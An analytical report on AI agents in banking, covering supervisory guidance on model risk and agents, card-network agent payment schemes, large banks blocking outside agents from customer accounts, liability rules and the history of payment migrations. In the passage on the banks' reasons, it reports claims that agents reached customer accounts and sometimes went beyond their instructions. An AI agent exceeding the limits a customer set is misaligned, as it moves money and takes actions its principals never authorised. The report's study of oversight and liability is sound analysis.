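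Russell describes how the agents work but gives no error rate. When Mellon installed its fraud model in the 1990s, its managers could say how many frauds it caught each day and how many calls that took. Similar figures for the payment checker would be more informative than the number of digital employees.

No bank appears to have announced an agent that can release customers' payments or post to their accounts without approval. Of the agents announced, BNY's payment checker is the most closely involved in moving money. It could contribute to a bad payment if it passed a wrong instruction and the next person in line trusted it. In February 2026 Goldman Sachs told CNBC that it was building agents with Anthropic to account for trades and to vet new clients, and accounting for a trade is close to posting it. But banks don't have to publish the permissions they give to software, so the lack of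 an announcement is only weak evidence that no such agent exists.

Ordinary software already moves money without anyone approving each payment. A standing order pays the rent every month, for example, and nobody at the bank reviews it. But the customer has set the payee, amount and date in advance, whereas an agent would have to choose at least one of them.

### America's rules for models, and the gap they leave

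Model risk management is the set of checks that supervisors expect banks to make on models before and during use. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued the main American guidance in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, which clearly includes a fraud score. Bank staff should first examine whether the model's design makes sense, including its assumptions and data. They then compare its output with what happened, for example by checking whether about half the purchases with a 50% score were fraudulent. They keep monitoring the model after that, because a good model can become less accurate over time. Reviewers need enough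 independence and standing in the bank to force a change, which the guidance calls "effective challenge".

The 2026 version is looser than the old one. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide what controls these systems need through their own risk management.

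This document therefore gives a $40 billion bank detailed guidance on the model that scores a purchase, but none on an agent that reads the score and decides what to do about it. That is odd, since the agent can do more damage. The omission makes some sense, though, because agents are much harder than scoring models to test on past cases. Applying the old checks unchanged might have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety.

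The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

By June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were both raising AI in every routine bank examination, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters. Examiners asked how banks limited what a model could do, how people reviewed its work and whether anyone could shut it down in an emergency. They treated this mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. In September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, gave those agencies their own list of questions and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By October regulators were stepping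 up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

### What supervisors now say about agents

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. The framework calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence, but the term refers to the same systems.

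Under the framework, risk depends on what could go wrong and how much freedom the software has. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). This is close to sorting agents by their level of authority, so a bank can't make an agent safe just by choosing older technology.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework separates two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", which fits an agent that acts within set limits, a person watches the agent and can step in.

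Whether employees should check every payment or only watch the agent depends partly on volume. Suppose an agent prepares 2,000 payments a day and an employee spends 30 seconds checking each one. That takes nearly 17 hours, so the bank needs at least two people working on it full-time. One person may be enough to watch the agent, but a bad payment on Fedwire would be final before anybody noticed it. The framework lets a bank weigh volume, reversibility and other factors, but does not specify when to choose each option.

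The OCC framework creates no new requirements for banks, and it describes nearly every control as something a bank "may" do. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, advises reading it as a guide to what examiners could ask. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text. The OCC therefore gave its own AI about as much authority as the banks it supervises give theirs.

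International bodies have reached similar conclusions. In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for AI in finance and asked for comments by 22 July. According to Certavixx Technologies, a company that submitted comments, the proposed controls for agents include a separate identity for each agent, a list of forbidden actions, a way to switch the agent off, and dual authorisation for financial transactions, which normally means that two parties must approve each one.

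The company argued that controls should depend on what an agent has permission to do. It described one AI model in three jobs: drafting internal research, recommending loan decisions to a human underwriter, and making payments within limits set by a company's treasury. Rules based only on the technology would treat all three alike, and so would be too strict for the research job or too lax for the payments job. In its final report in October, the FSB told firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB's advice is not binding, but its members can write it into their own rules.

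### Credit scoring and outside suppliers in Europe

The European Union has gone further than the United States by passing a general law on AI. Its AI Act classes systems that judge a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. Before using a high-risk system, a lender must assess how it could affect people's rights. It must also keep the system's logs and assign trained staff to oversee it.

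An agent that reads a loan applicant's bank statements and recommends a score would probably fall under these duties, even if an employee made the final decision. Making payments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agent that could send a million euros might be subject to fewer duties under the Act than one that can only advise on a €5,000 loan. The Act mainly protects individuals from unfair treatment and leaves the safety of payments to banking rules.

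The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards firms would need were not ready. A December 2027 start would be 16 months late, the same delay as for the start of Swift's new message format.

Rules on suppliers affect a much wider range of agents, because few firms build their own models from scratch. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of firms ran internal processes on outside companies' models. OpenAI supplied 76% of firms, and the top three cloud providers served more than 80%. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for work it hands to a technology supplier. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and plan how it would leave a supplier that supports an important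 function. American guidance from 2023 also holds banks responsible for what their suppliers do for them.

Switching to another company's model is hard for a bank, even if its software lets it move an agent in an afternoon. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to test everything again. If the bank stays, the supplier may still update its model and change how the agent behaves.

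### Is regulation the main brake?

Bankers often blame regulation for slow progress with AI, and the surveys partly support them. In the Cambridge survey, 69% of firms wanted clearer regulatory guidance. Traditional institutions, which generally face heavier supervision, trailed fintechs on agents by 12 percentage points.

But the same traditional institutions were ahead on generative AI in general, by 75% to 69%, and their supervisors were no more lenient about that. Something else must be holding back their agents, and old software is a likely cause. An assistant that drafts text can work in a separate window, but an agent has to connect to the systems where the bank keeps its records, and a core banking system from the 1970s offers few safe ways to connect. Of the technology companies that sell AI to financial firms, 46% said their clients had trouble with old and disconnected systems.

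Poor or missing data was the main obstacle for firms adopting AI, cited by 40% of them and by 49% of traditional institutions. Among AI suppliers, 72% saw problems with the quality and completeness of their clients' data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes that data and a shortage of skilled people were also the top two barriers in its 2020 survey, before ChatGPT and long before anyone proposed rules for agents. Regulation may still contribute to the data problem, since 41% of suppliers mentioned restrictions on sharing data, some of which are legal.

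Banks have their own reasons to be careful. Seventy percent of firms worried about false or unreliable AI output, the same share as among regulators, and 55% named the loss of human oversight as a top risk. Traditional institutions worried more about losing oversight than regulators did. A bank with that concern would keep an employee in charge of payments even if no supervisor asked it to.

AI's value is also difficult to measure, according to 55% of firms and 76% of large institutions. Falcon, the fraud model, spread quickly in the 1990s partly because it typically paid for itself within a year. A chief financial officer who can't see a similar saving from an AI agent has good reason to keep it in the pilot stage.

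Uncertainty may slow banks as much as strict rules do. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes April's guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. It cites a report that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left gaps in cover. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of lawsuits in 2021, which was probably small, but a bank that fears being sued may want a rule it can cite in its defence.

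In April, American supervisors dropped the 2011 guidance and exempted agents from its replacement, which could eventually provide a better test of how much regulation slows adoption. If the guidance was the main obstacle, agents at large American banks should start leaving the pilot stage noticeably faster. The Cambridge survey closed three months too early to show whether they are. For now, the evidence suggests that data, old systems and doubts about value hold back agents that read and propose more than regulation does. Supervisors' insistence on approval probably matters more for agents that would move money, though few banks seem eager to give up approval.

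### A study that found early losses

Some evidence also suggests that AI has so far cost banks more than it has earned them. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) links Securities and Exchange Commission filings to Federal Reserve data for 809 American financial institutions from 2018 to 2025. At banks that adopted generative AI, return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' money, fell by 4.28 percentage points. For a bank with $1 billion of equity and $100 million of profit, that would cut profit to about $57 million.

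The method, synthetic difference-in-differences, compares the adopters with banks that did not adopt, giving more weight to those whose profits had moved like the adopters' before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two groups afterwards. Kikuchi attributes the loss to the upfront cost of computers, staff and new systems, and expects the investment to pay off later.

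This large loss should be interpreted cautiously. Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its filings mention generative AI, so a bank could qualify by warning investors about AI-powered fraud. The study measures profit, which falls when a bank invests heavily, even if its staff are getting more done. Interest rates were also rising fast, and several American banks failed in early 2023. If these conditions hurt adopters more than the comparison banks, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include that harm. The study also covers generative AI in general and doesn't measure the effect of agents separately.

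The paper reports that small banks lost 517 basis points and larger ones 129, but its abstract defines small banks as the bottom quarter by assets and its introduction as the bottom three quarters. The second definition fits the reported average loss of 428 basis points, since the average would be 420 if three quarters of the adopters were small and 226 if only a quarter were. The larger loss at small banks also contradicts one of the paper's hypotheses, that large banks would suffer more because their systems are more complicated.

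The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance got much more positive results by asking firms directly: 40% said AI had raised their profits, and 43% said it had made no difference. Those firms were judging their own projects, and firms enthusiastic about AI were more likely to reply, so the survey probably errs in the other direction, toward overstating the gains.

Kikuchi also finds that a bank's profits tend to rise when banks of similar size adopt AI, and warns that the industry is becoming "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in one popular model could hit many banks at once. Profits that move together are weak evidence of this coupling, because banks of similar size often make similar loans. The warning is still reasonable, since most firms in the Cambridge survey used the same AI supplier.

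## AI agents that pay on a customer's behalf

A bank that runs its own agent, as BNY does with its payment checker, issues the agent's login and can switch it off. A customer's agent works for the customer, and the bank did not choose it, cannot test it and may not know it is there. One example is Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, which sends emails and books travel. Users can also connect their financial accounts and get advice on balances, spending and investments, according to *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026).

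An AI agent can pay on a customer's behalf in two main ways. It can use a payment credential made for it, which card networks and technology companies have been building since 2025. Or it can log in to the customer's bank with the customer's password, which several of the largest American financial firms refused to allow in October 2026.

### An agent's purchase, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a 55-inch television for no more than $500 before Friday. Mastercard announced its Agent Pay scheme and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce within a day of each other in April 2025. Both handle such a purchase in roughly the same way:

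1. The customer registers a card with the agent. The bank checks that the request comes from the cardholder, and the network issues a token, a substitute card number tied to that agent.
2. The customer approves the instruction, typically with a fingerprint or face scan on a phone. The network links the spending limit and other conditions to the token.
3. The agent finds a television and identifies itself to the shop. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, it adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which the shop checks against the agent's published key. Without this, the shop's software for blocking bots might turn the agent away.
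4. The agent pays with the token, and the charge travels over the ordinary card network. The network can refuse it if the price is $650 or the agent tries to pay on Saturday.
5. The customer's bank scores the purchase for fraud and approves or declines it, as with any card payment.
6. If something goes wrong, the customer disputes the charge with the bank, which may be able to take the money back from the shop under the usual card rules.

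Technology companies have published open protocols that cover some of the same steps. The table describes them as they first appeared:

| | Agent Payments Protocol (Google) | Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | x402 (Coinbase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | May 2025 |
| Record of consent | Signed "mandates" for the instruction and the basket | Customer confirms the order in the chat | Signature from the agent's wallet |
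| Limits | Written into the mandate | Token valid for one shop, up to a maximum amount | Wallet's balance and any spending rules its owner sets |
| Disputes | Depend on the payment method | Card rules, if the customer pays by card | No built-in way to reverse a payment |

Google's protocol deals most directly with purchases an agent makes while the customer is absent. The customer signs an instruction in advance, and the agent must keep within it. If the customer is present, they sign the final basket, including its price and contents.

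Coinbase's x402 payment protocol suits tiny purchases, such as a cent for one answer from a database. The seller answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin (a digital token that tracks the dollar), and the seller checks the payment and sends the data. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects decentralised finance, which uses blockchains instead of banks, to be the first testing ground for agents that trade with one another. Software can already control a blockchain wallet directly, whereas a bank has to vet each account holder and decide who is liable.

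The public counts of agent payments are small or hard to interpret. In December 2025, about eight months after announcing its scheme, Visa said agents had completed hundreds of purchases with its partners. Its network handles hundreds of millions of payments a day. x402's developers counted more than 100 million payments by the same month, but a surge that autumn came largely from people buying speculative tokens, so the total is a poor guide to ordinary commerce. Both figures predate Muse, and use has probably grown since.

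### Four firms refuse in one week

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors, "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in." Within days Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab had described similar limits. The positions come from Hong, from Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, from Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, and from PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026):

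| Firm | What it refuses | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that use customers' banking credentials | Data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Agents moving deposits without a person's approval, while it works out who is liable | Authorised connections that read balances |
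| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised logins, and any agent moving money | Connections that Schwab controls, through which some clients trade |

Open banking providers, such as Plaid, pass account data from a bank to an app with the customer's permission. Muse's finance feature uses Plaid, so the refusals alone did not end its access to balances.

Schwab is running a trial in which traders can connect one AI model through a channel where Schwab controls the login, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). The model can help place trades but cannot send money out. A bad trade can be expensive, but clients still own whatever they bought, whereas money that an agent sends to a stranger may be gone.

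Other firms followed. Morgan Stanley has reportedly begun blocking outside agents, and some of Canada's largest banks have banned them, according to Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada’s biggest banks as fears grow* (2026). Barmann (2026) reported in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks were also rewriting their terms of service to bar the agents.

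Agents seem to have made few login attempts. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, and took this as a sign that few clients wanted to hand over their passwords. But Schwab can count only the attempts it detects, so it would miss an agent that successfully imitates a customer's browser.

### The banks' reasons

Banks designed their login and fraud checks for people, as two industry leaders pointed out at a banking conference in June (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). A bank may treat an unfamiliar device or odd behaviour on its website as a sign of theft, and an agent using a customer's password can produce both. If the bank starts ignoring those signs, it also makes theft easier.

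A password also gives an agent too much power, because it usually lets the agent do everything the customer can do online. A person who wants an agent only to check a balance may also be letting it send payments. Unlike a password, the token in a card scheme can carry a spending limit, such as $500.

Some evidence suggests that agents have misused this access. Axios reported on 22 October that agents had reached customers' accounts at major banks and sometimes appeared to go beyond their instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. Hong also cites a case in which criminals allegedly used three AI agents to breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. The case is a good reason for banks to strengthen their defences, but it is weak evidence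 about the risks of a customer's assistant because the agents were the criminals' own.

Liability was the other main reason. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it is working with agent developers on rules for who pays when an agent makes a mistake. It hopes to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money an agent has moved.

### The case against the refusals

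Banks also have a financial reason to keep these agents out, because an agent could move customers' money to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that compares the average American checking account, which pays 0.1%, with accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. For a household with $10,000 in checking, an agent that moved the money could raise the interest from $10 a year to at least $330.

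JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. The real cost would probably be lower, since people and businesses need some of that money for bills. But American lenders were concerned enough about losing deposits to raise the issue with regulators.

Some of the firms are also building rival tools. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, a sweep service, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. Sweep services usually move idle cash to where it earns more, which is what the banks fear outside agents will do. A customer could fairly ask why a bank's software may do this when software the customer chose may not. According to PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest AI users rely mainly on AI to manage their money, but these users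 are not typical customers.

Other firms have allowed more. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could connect outside agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases without approving each one. In August the German firm Scalable Capital opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers had to approve trades and the assistants could not make payments or withdrawals. Scalable Capital was advertising its openness to AI and still did not let assistants make payments, which suggests that the American banks' safety concerns are not just a pretext.

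The competition complaint will be easier to judge once the banks' new controls are ready. JPMorgan says it is building tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents out until those tools are in place. If it then admits only its own agent, or charges rivals heavily for access, the complaint will look much stronger.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must let licensed outside companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and may deny them access only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. The developer of an AI agent could start payments through one of these companies instead of asking for the customer's bank password. The customer would normally still have to approve each payment.

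### Who bears the loss

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. If a thief steals a customer's password and sends $800, the transfer is unauthorised. A customer who reports the theft within two business days of learning about it loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500, and a customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more on later transfers. A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. A different rule caps the loss from unauthorised credit card use at $50.

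The EU directive generally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

Both sets of rules depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is difficult to answer when an agent made it:

| What happened | Regulation E | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password | Unauthorised, so the customer's loss is capped | Unauthorised, so the bank refunds nearly all of it |
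| An agent with the password sent money the customer never mentioned | The customer probably bears the loss | Probably unauthorised, but the bank may argue that sharing the password was gross negligence |
| An agent followed its instructions but chose badly | Authorised, so no refund | Authorised, so no refund |
| A fake shop deceived the agent | Unclear | Unclear |

In the United States, the closest guidance on an AI agent that exceeds its instructions is the official commentary on Regulation E, which covers customers who give a family member or co-worker access to their account. If that person exceeds the customer's permission, the customer is liable until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. But the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent's developer as the person, or treat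 the agent as a tool the customer used. Either reading would probably leave the customer with the loss, although the first might make it easier to bring a claim against the developer.

Bank of America took a similar position in an October email, telling customers that if they share their credentials, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026) notes in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that this does not override the federal protections. If hackers stole the password from the agent's developer and emptied the account, the transfers would still be unauthorised. Dimon has also argued that customers who authorise agents must bear the responsibility, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. In December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair,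 according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

Better records would settle only some of these disputes. If the agent buys the television for $650, the signed instruction shows that it broke the $500 limit. But suppose the customer wanted a new television without saying so, and the agent buys a refurbished one for $490 on Thursday. The agent has met every condition, and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. The customer can ask the shop to take the television back or complain to the agent's developer, but has little basis for disputing the payment.

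European rules require customers to confirm most online payments with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the confirmation must be tied to a specific amount and payee. This is a problem for a customer who tells an agent to find the best offer by Friday, because the customer knows neither the amount nor the payee in advance. The rules allow exceptions, such as for small payments and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. A payment provider with a low enough fraud rate can also skip the confirmation for online payments of up to €500 that it judges low-risk, so a €500 television from an unfamiliar shop might qualify. Customers would usually have to confirm larger payments.

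Courts may eventually put more responsibility on the companies that supply agents. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) discusses a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The ruling supports holding a bank responsible for its own agent, but it gives less guidance on Muse, because the bank did not supply the software. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a congressional committee in September that AI laboratories should not receive immunity and developers should answer for their products.

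### What the institutions would have to agree on

A bank can block an agent's login without anyone's help. It can also open a connection that only reads balances, if an open banking provider supports it. Payments by outside agents need much wider agreement, starting with how to recognise an agent.

*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities for agents could solve many of the problems. Visa's protocol has agents sign their requests to shops. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, are developing a standard called Poppy that would show a business when an agent is acting for a customer and what the customer has allowed. Each standard is useful only if agent developers, shops and banks adopt it. If several survive, a shop may have to support all of them or turn some customers' agents away.

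Shops, payment networks and banks also need a shared record of the customer's consent and a quick way to cancel it. If a customer withdraws permission on Wednesday and only the agent's developer finds out, the bank could still pay for a television the agent buys on Thursday.

Liability is probably the hardest part. For card purchases, Visa and Mastercard could divide the losses in their own rules, as they did for counterfeit cards when shops were slow to accept chips. Transfers between bank accounts run over several systems, and no single card network sets the terms for all of them. Bank of America's talks with developers could produce a contract, but it would not bind other banks or reduce customers' rights under Regulation E. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions, and officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an agent and who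 pays when it makes a mistake.

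## What made some changes fast and others slow

Payments by outside agents would need wide agreement. Financial institutions have had to make changes together before, and the changes that reached near-complete use did so two to twelve years after the decision.

The table gives Pix and FedNow separate rows. Slippage here means the delay to the main deadline set by someone who could enforce it. For FedNow, that deadline was the launch.

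| Change | Decision | First live use | Near-complete use | Slippage | Who had to move | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's new format | 2018 | March 2023 | November 2025 | None | More than 11,500 institutions | Operator's end date |
| Fedwire's new format | October 2017 | July 2025 | July 2025 | 20 months | Thousands of banks | Single-day switch |
| Europe's common credit transfers | March 2012 (the law) | January 2008 | February 2014 | 6 months | Banks and their business customers | Law |
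| American chip cards | August 2011 | 2015 | About 2023 | None for shops | Banks and millions of shops | Liability shift |
| Pix | December 2018 | November 2020 | No old system to replace | Not clear | 35 large institutions | Central bank's order |
| FedNow | August 2019 | July 2023 | Not reached | None | About 9,000 institutions, if they choose | Nothing |
| TSB's core system | December 2015 | April 2018 | April 2018 | 5½ months | One bank and its suppliers | The bank's own date |
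| Falcon fraud models | Each bank's own | 1992 | 65% of card transactions by 2001 | No date set | Each bank alone | Savings on fraud |

Fedwire completed the change 20 months late. In October 2017 the Federal Reserve (2017) announced that the change would end in late 2023, and the detailed timetable gave November. Banks switched in July 2025.

The next table gives the durations in months, assuming that Swift's users decided in mid-2018, and that American chip payments began in earnest with the October 2015 liability shift and passed 90% in mid-2023.

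| Change | Decision to first live use | First live use to near-complete use | Decision to near-complete use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | 57 | 32 | 89 |
| Fedwire | 93 | 0 | 93 |
| Common credit transfers | Live before the law | 73 | 23 |
| Chip cards | 50 | 92 | 142 |
| Pix | 23 | | |
| FedNow | 47 | More than 36 | More than 83 |
| TSB | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Falcon | | More than 109 | |
| Median of the exact figures | About 48 | 32 | 89 |

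The typical change therefore took about four years to go live and seven and a half to reach near-complete use. The range is wide, from just under two years to about twelve.

The median delay is about three months, and delays range from none to 20 months. These figures understate the delays because they leave out deadlines for parts of each change. Swift's start date slipped by 16 months, although its end date did not. The first Fedwire banks were due to switch in March 2022, but none did until 40 months later. American fuel pumps got 42 extra months, and Europe's old formats ended 43 months after the industry's own deadline. Using the longest delay in each case raises the median to 28 months.

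The three projects that missed their main deadline overran by similar proportions. The Fedwire plan allowed 73 months and the change took 20 more, or 27%. Europe's law allowed 22 months and lawmakers added six, also 27%. TSB allowed 23 months and overran by 24%. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when Swift and FedNow didn't overrun.

### Six explanations for delay

The number of parties involved is the simplest explanation for how long a change took, but it doesn't fit every case. TSB needed only its suppliers and took 28 months, while chip cards needed millions of shops and took about twelve years. Europe's common payments covered an area with over 20 million businesses, according to Agence Europe's *SEPA transition period extended by six months*, and one clearing system alone could reach more than 4,700 institutions, according to EBA CLEARING (2014). Yet most credit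 transfers moved to the common payments within 14 months.

A change can be slow even when one institution can make it alone. A central bank can decide for itself to install real-time gross settlement, which settles each payment individually, as Fedwire does. In *Technology Diffusion within Central Banking*, Bech and Hobijn counted three central banks with such a system in 1985 and 93 out of 174 at the end of 2006. They found that adoption followed an S-shaped curve, and that income per head, the price of equipment and patterns of trade explained much of the difference between countries. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 90% of central banks in about 2017. That agrees with *The quest for speed in payments* (2017), which describes worldwide adoption within 30 years.

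A compulsory date has better support as an explanation for fast adoption. European direct debits hardly moved to the SEPA system until the legal deadline was close. But Swift's address rule also had a date, which Swift deferred, and Falcon spread to most of the world's card transactions without one. Legal deadlines can also vary by country. Some euro countries used all six extra months that the law allowed in 2014 and others used less, according to The Global Treasurer's *SEPA 2014 and Beyond*.

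Adoption speed also depends on who bears the loss from waiting, though not as consistently as the theory suggests. A bank without a fraud model paid for the fraud it missed, which helps explain why Falcon spread quickly. American restaurants lost little to counterfeit cards and were the slowest merchants to accept chip cards. But in the same data, department and clothing stores had the heaviest fraud losses and still took a smaller share of their sales by chip than grocers did. Large stores with complicated tills may have needed longer to switch, regardless of their losses.

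Swift's address deadline failed because meeting it depended on customers' data. European direct debits depended on outside data at least as much, yet companies solved the problem within months. The difference may be whom they had to ask. A gym could ask its members and their banks for account numbers and mandates, and it could not collect fees for long without them. A company with foreign suppliers had to chase people who had no deadline of their own, and its old-style payments were still going through.

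Competing projects delayed Fedwire, because small banks needed the same technicians for FedNow. A delay to one project can also delay others. One example on Finextra's list is a euro-area system for managing collateral. The European Central Bank put it back by a year after delaying its settlement system because of Swift. The slowest members can also hold up a whole group. In October 2023 the European Payments Council postponed a format update by four months because at least two large countries might not have been ready. Swift, however, kept its final deadline, four months after the Fedwire switch, although many American banks had to prepare for both.

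The last explanation is that institutions go slowly when they can't undo a mistake. Fedwire fits, because it had a long testing period before a switch that nobody could undo. The operator deleted any old-format message that reached it after closing time on 11 July 2025, as Federal Reserve Financial Services had warned in *On the Wire* (2025). Pix doesn't fit, because its payments are hard to recover and it spread faster than anything else in the table. TSB doesn't fit either, because it hurried a change it couldn't reverse. Irreversible errors seem to slow a change mainly when the people who set the timetable expect to be held responsible for them.

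Two of the six explanations account for most of the differences in speed. Swift's and Europe's users did much of their migration in the last months before the deadline, so an enforceable date largely determined when they moved. Whether that date held depended on users getting the software and data they needed from others who were also under pressure.

### What larger samples add

Seven cases are too few to separate these causes statistically, but economists have studied hundreds of adoption decisions by individual banks. They often use hazard models, which estimate the chance that a bank without a technology will adopt it in the next period.

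Researchers have studied cash machines most. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, a study of American banks, found that a bank became more likely to install them as the share of its local rivals with machines grew. *Opening the “Black Box” of Network Externalities in Network Adoption* also found evidence of network effects, in banks' decisions to join an electronic banking network. Both studies support the idea that banks watch one another.

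The American study gives less support for compulsion. Some states required banks to share their cash machine systems, and this had a slightly negative but statistically insignificant effect on adoption. This is weak evidence against deadlines because the states required banks to share machines, not to install them. A bank gains less from having machines if it must open them to rivals' customers.

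Gourlay and Pentecost followed adoption in Britain from 1972 to 1997 and found that learning, growth, profitability and firm size mattered. They found little evidence that a firm's gain from adopting depended on how many other firms had already adopted.

Bank size may also explain some of what looks like a network effect. Kikuchi found that better-connected global banks joined Swift's faster payment service earlier, by about 16 days per unit of centrality. Controlling for total assets halves the estimate to about 8 days, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bigger banks adopted much sooner, but that result is also uncertain because the analysis covers only 17 banks and uses up to six explanatory variables.

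### One-day settlement as a check

The United States shortened the settlement time for share trades in 2024. This change is a useful test of the explanations above because they were formed without it. Settlement is when the money and the share change hands, some days after the trade. American markets used to take five business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, adopted a three-day limit in 1993. It adopted a two-day limit in March 2017, and firms had to comply by 5 September (SEC, 2017).

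If one side of a trade fails before settlement, the other may have to trade again at a worse price. The SEC (2023) explained in its one-day settlement rule that a shorter wait reduces this risk because fewer trades are waiting at any time and prices have less time to move. Moving from two days to one roughly halves the number of waiting trades. If daily price changes are independent, the variance of the total change grows in proportion to the number of days, so the typical move over one day is 1/√2, or 71%, of the typical move over two. Half as many trades, each with 71% of the price risk, leave about 35% of the original exposure.

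The SEC doubted that firms would speed up processing on their own. An investor who processes trades faster gains little until its broker does the same, and when one firm spends money on faster processing, other firms get part of the benefit. About 3,500 broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or themselves, filed financial reports with their regulator in late 2022, and the largest 1% held 80% of the assets.

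The industry had started first. In a letter to the SEC, *T+1 Transition Date* (2023), the trade association SIFMA dated its work to late 2020. DTCC, the company that clears and settles most American share trades, publicly argued for T+1 settlement in February 2021. *Markets to move to T+1 settlement by 2024* (Sherry, 2021) reported that in December 2021 the two organisations and the fund industry's association announced a plan to finish by the first half of 2024. More than 800 people had joined the working group.

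In February 2022 the SEC proposed 31 March 2024, well inside the industry's own target. Many firms now wanted 3 September. They argued that:

- they needed a long weekend to install and check the changes, and 31 March was not a bank holiday;
- Labor Day was the only long weekend in 2024 that Canada shared, and many shares trade in both countries;
- outside suppliers would not start work until the rule was final;
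- they had other technology projects, including the replacement of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

Many individual investors wrote to the SEC asking for an earlier date. On 15 February 2023 the SEC chose 28 May 2024, the day after Memorial Day, which gave firms just over 15 months. SIFMA "strongly" disagreed with the choice and said that rushing would add risk.

The hardest part was a step called affirmation. A fund manager who buys a block of shares tells the broker how to divide them among its funds, the broker confirms the details, and the manager or its custodian bank agrees to them. With two days to settle, much of this could wait until the morning after the trade. With one day, DTCC wanted firms to affirm at least 90% of trades by 9 p.m. on the day itself:

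| Date | Share of trades affirmed on the trade date |
|---|---|
| About 2011 | 45% |
| Early 2023 | About 68% |
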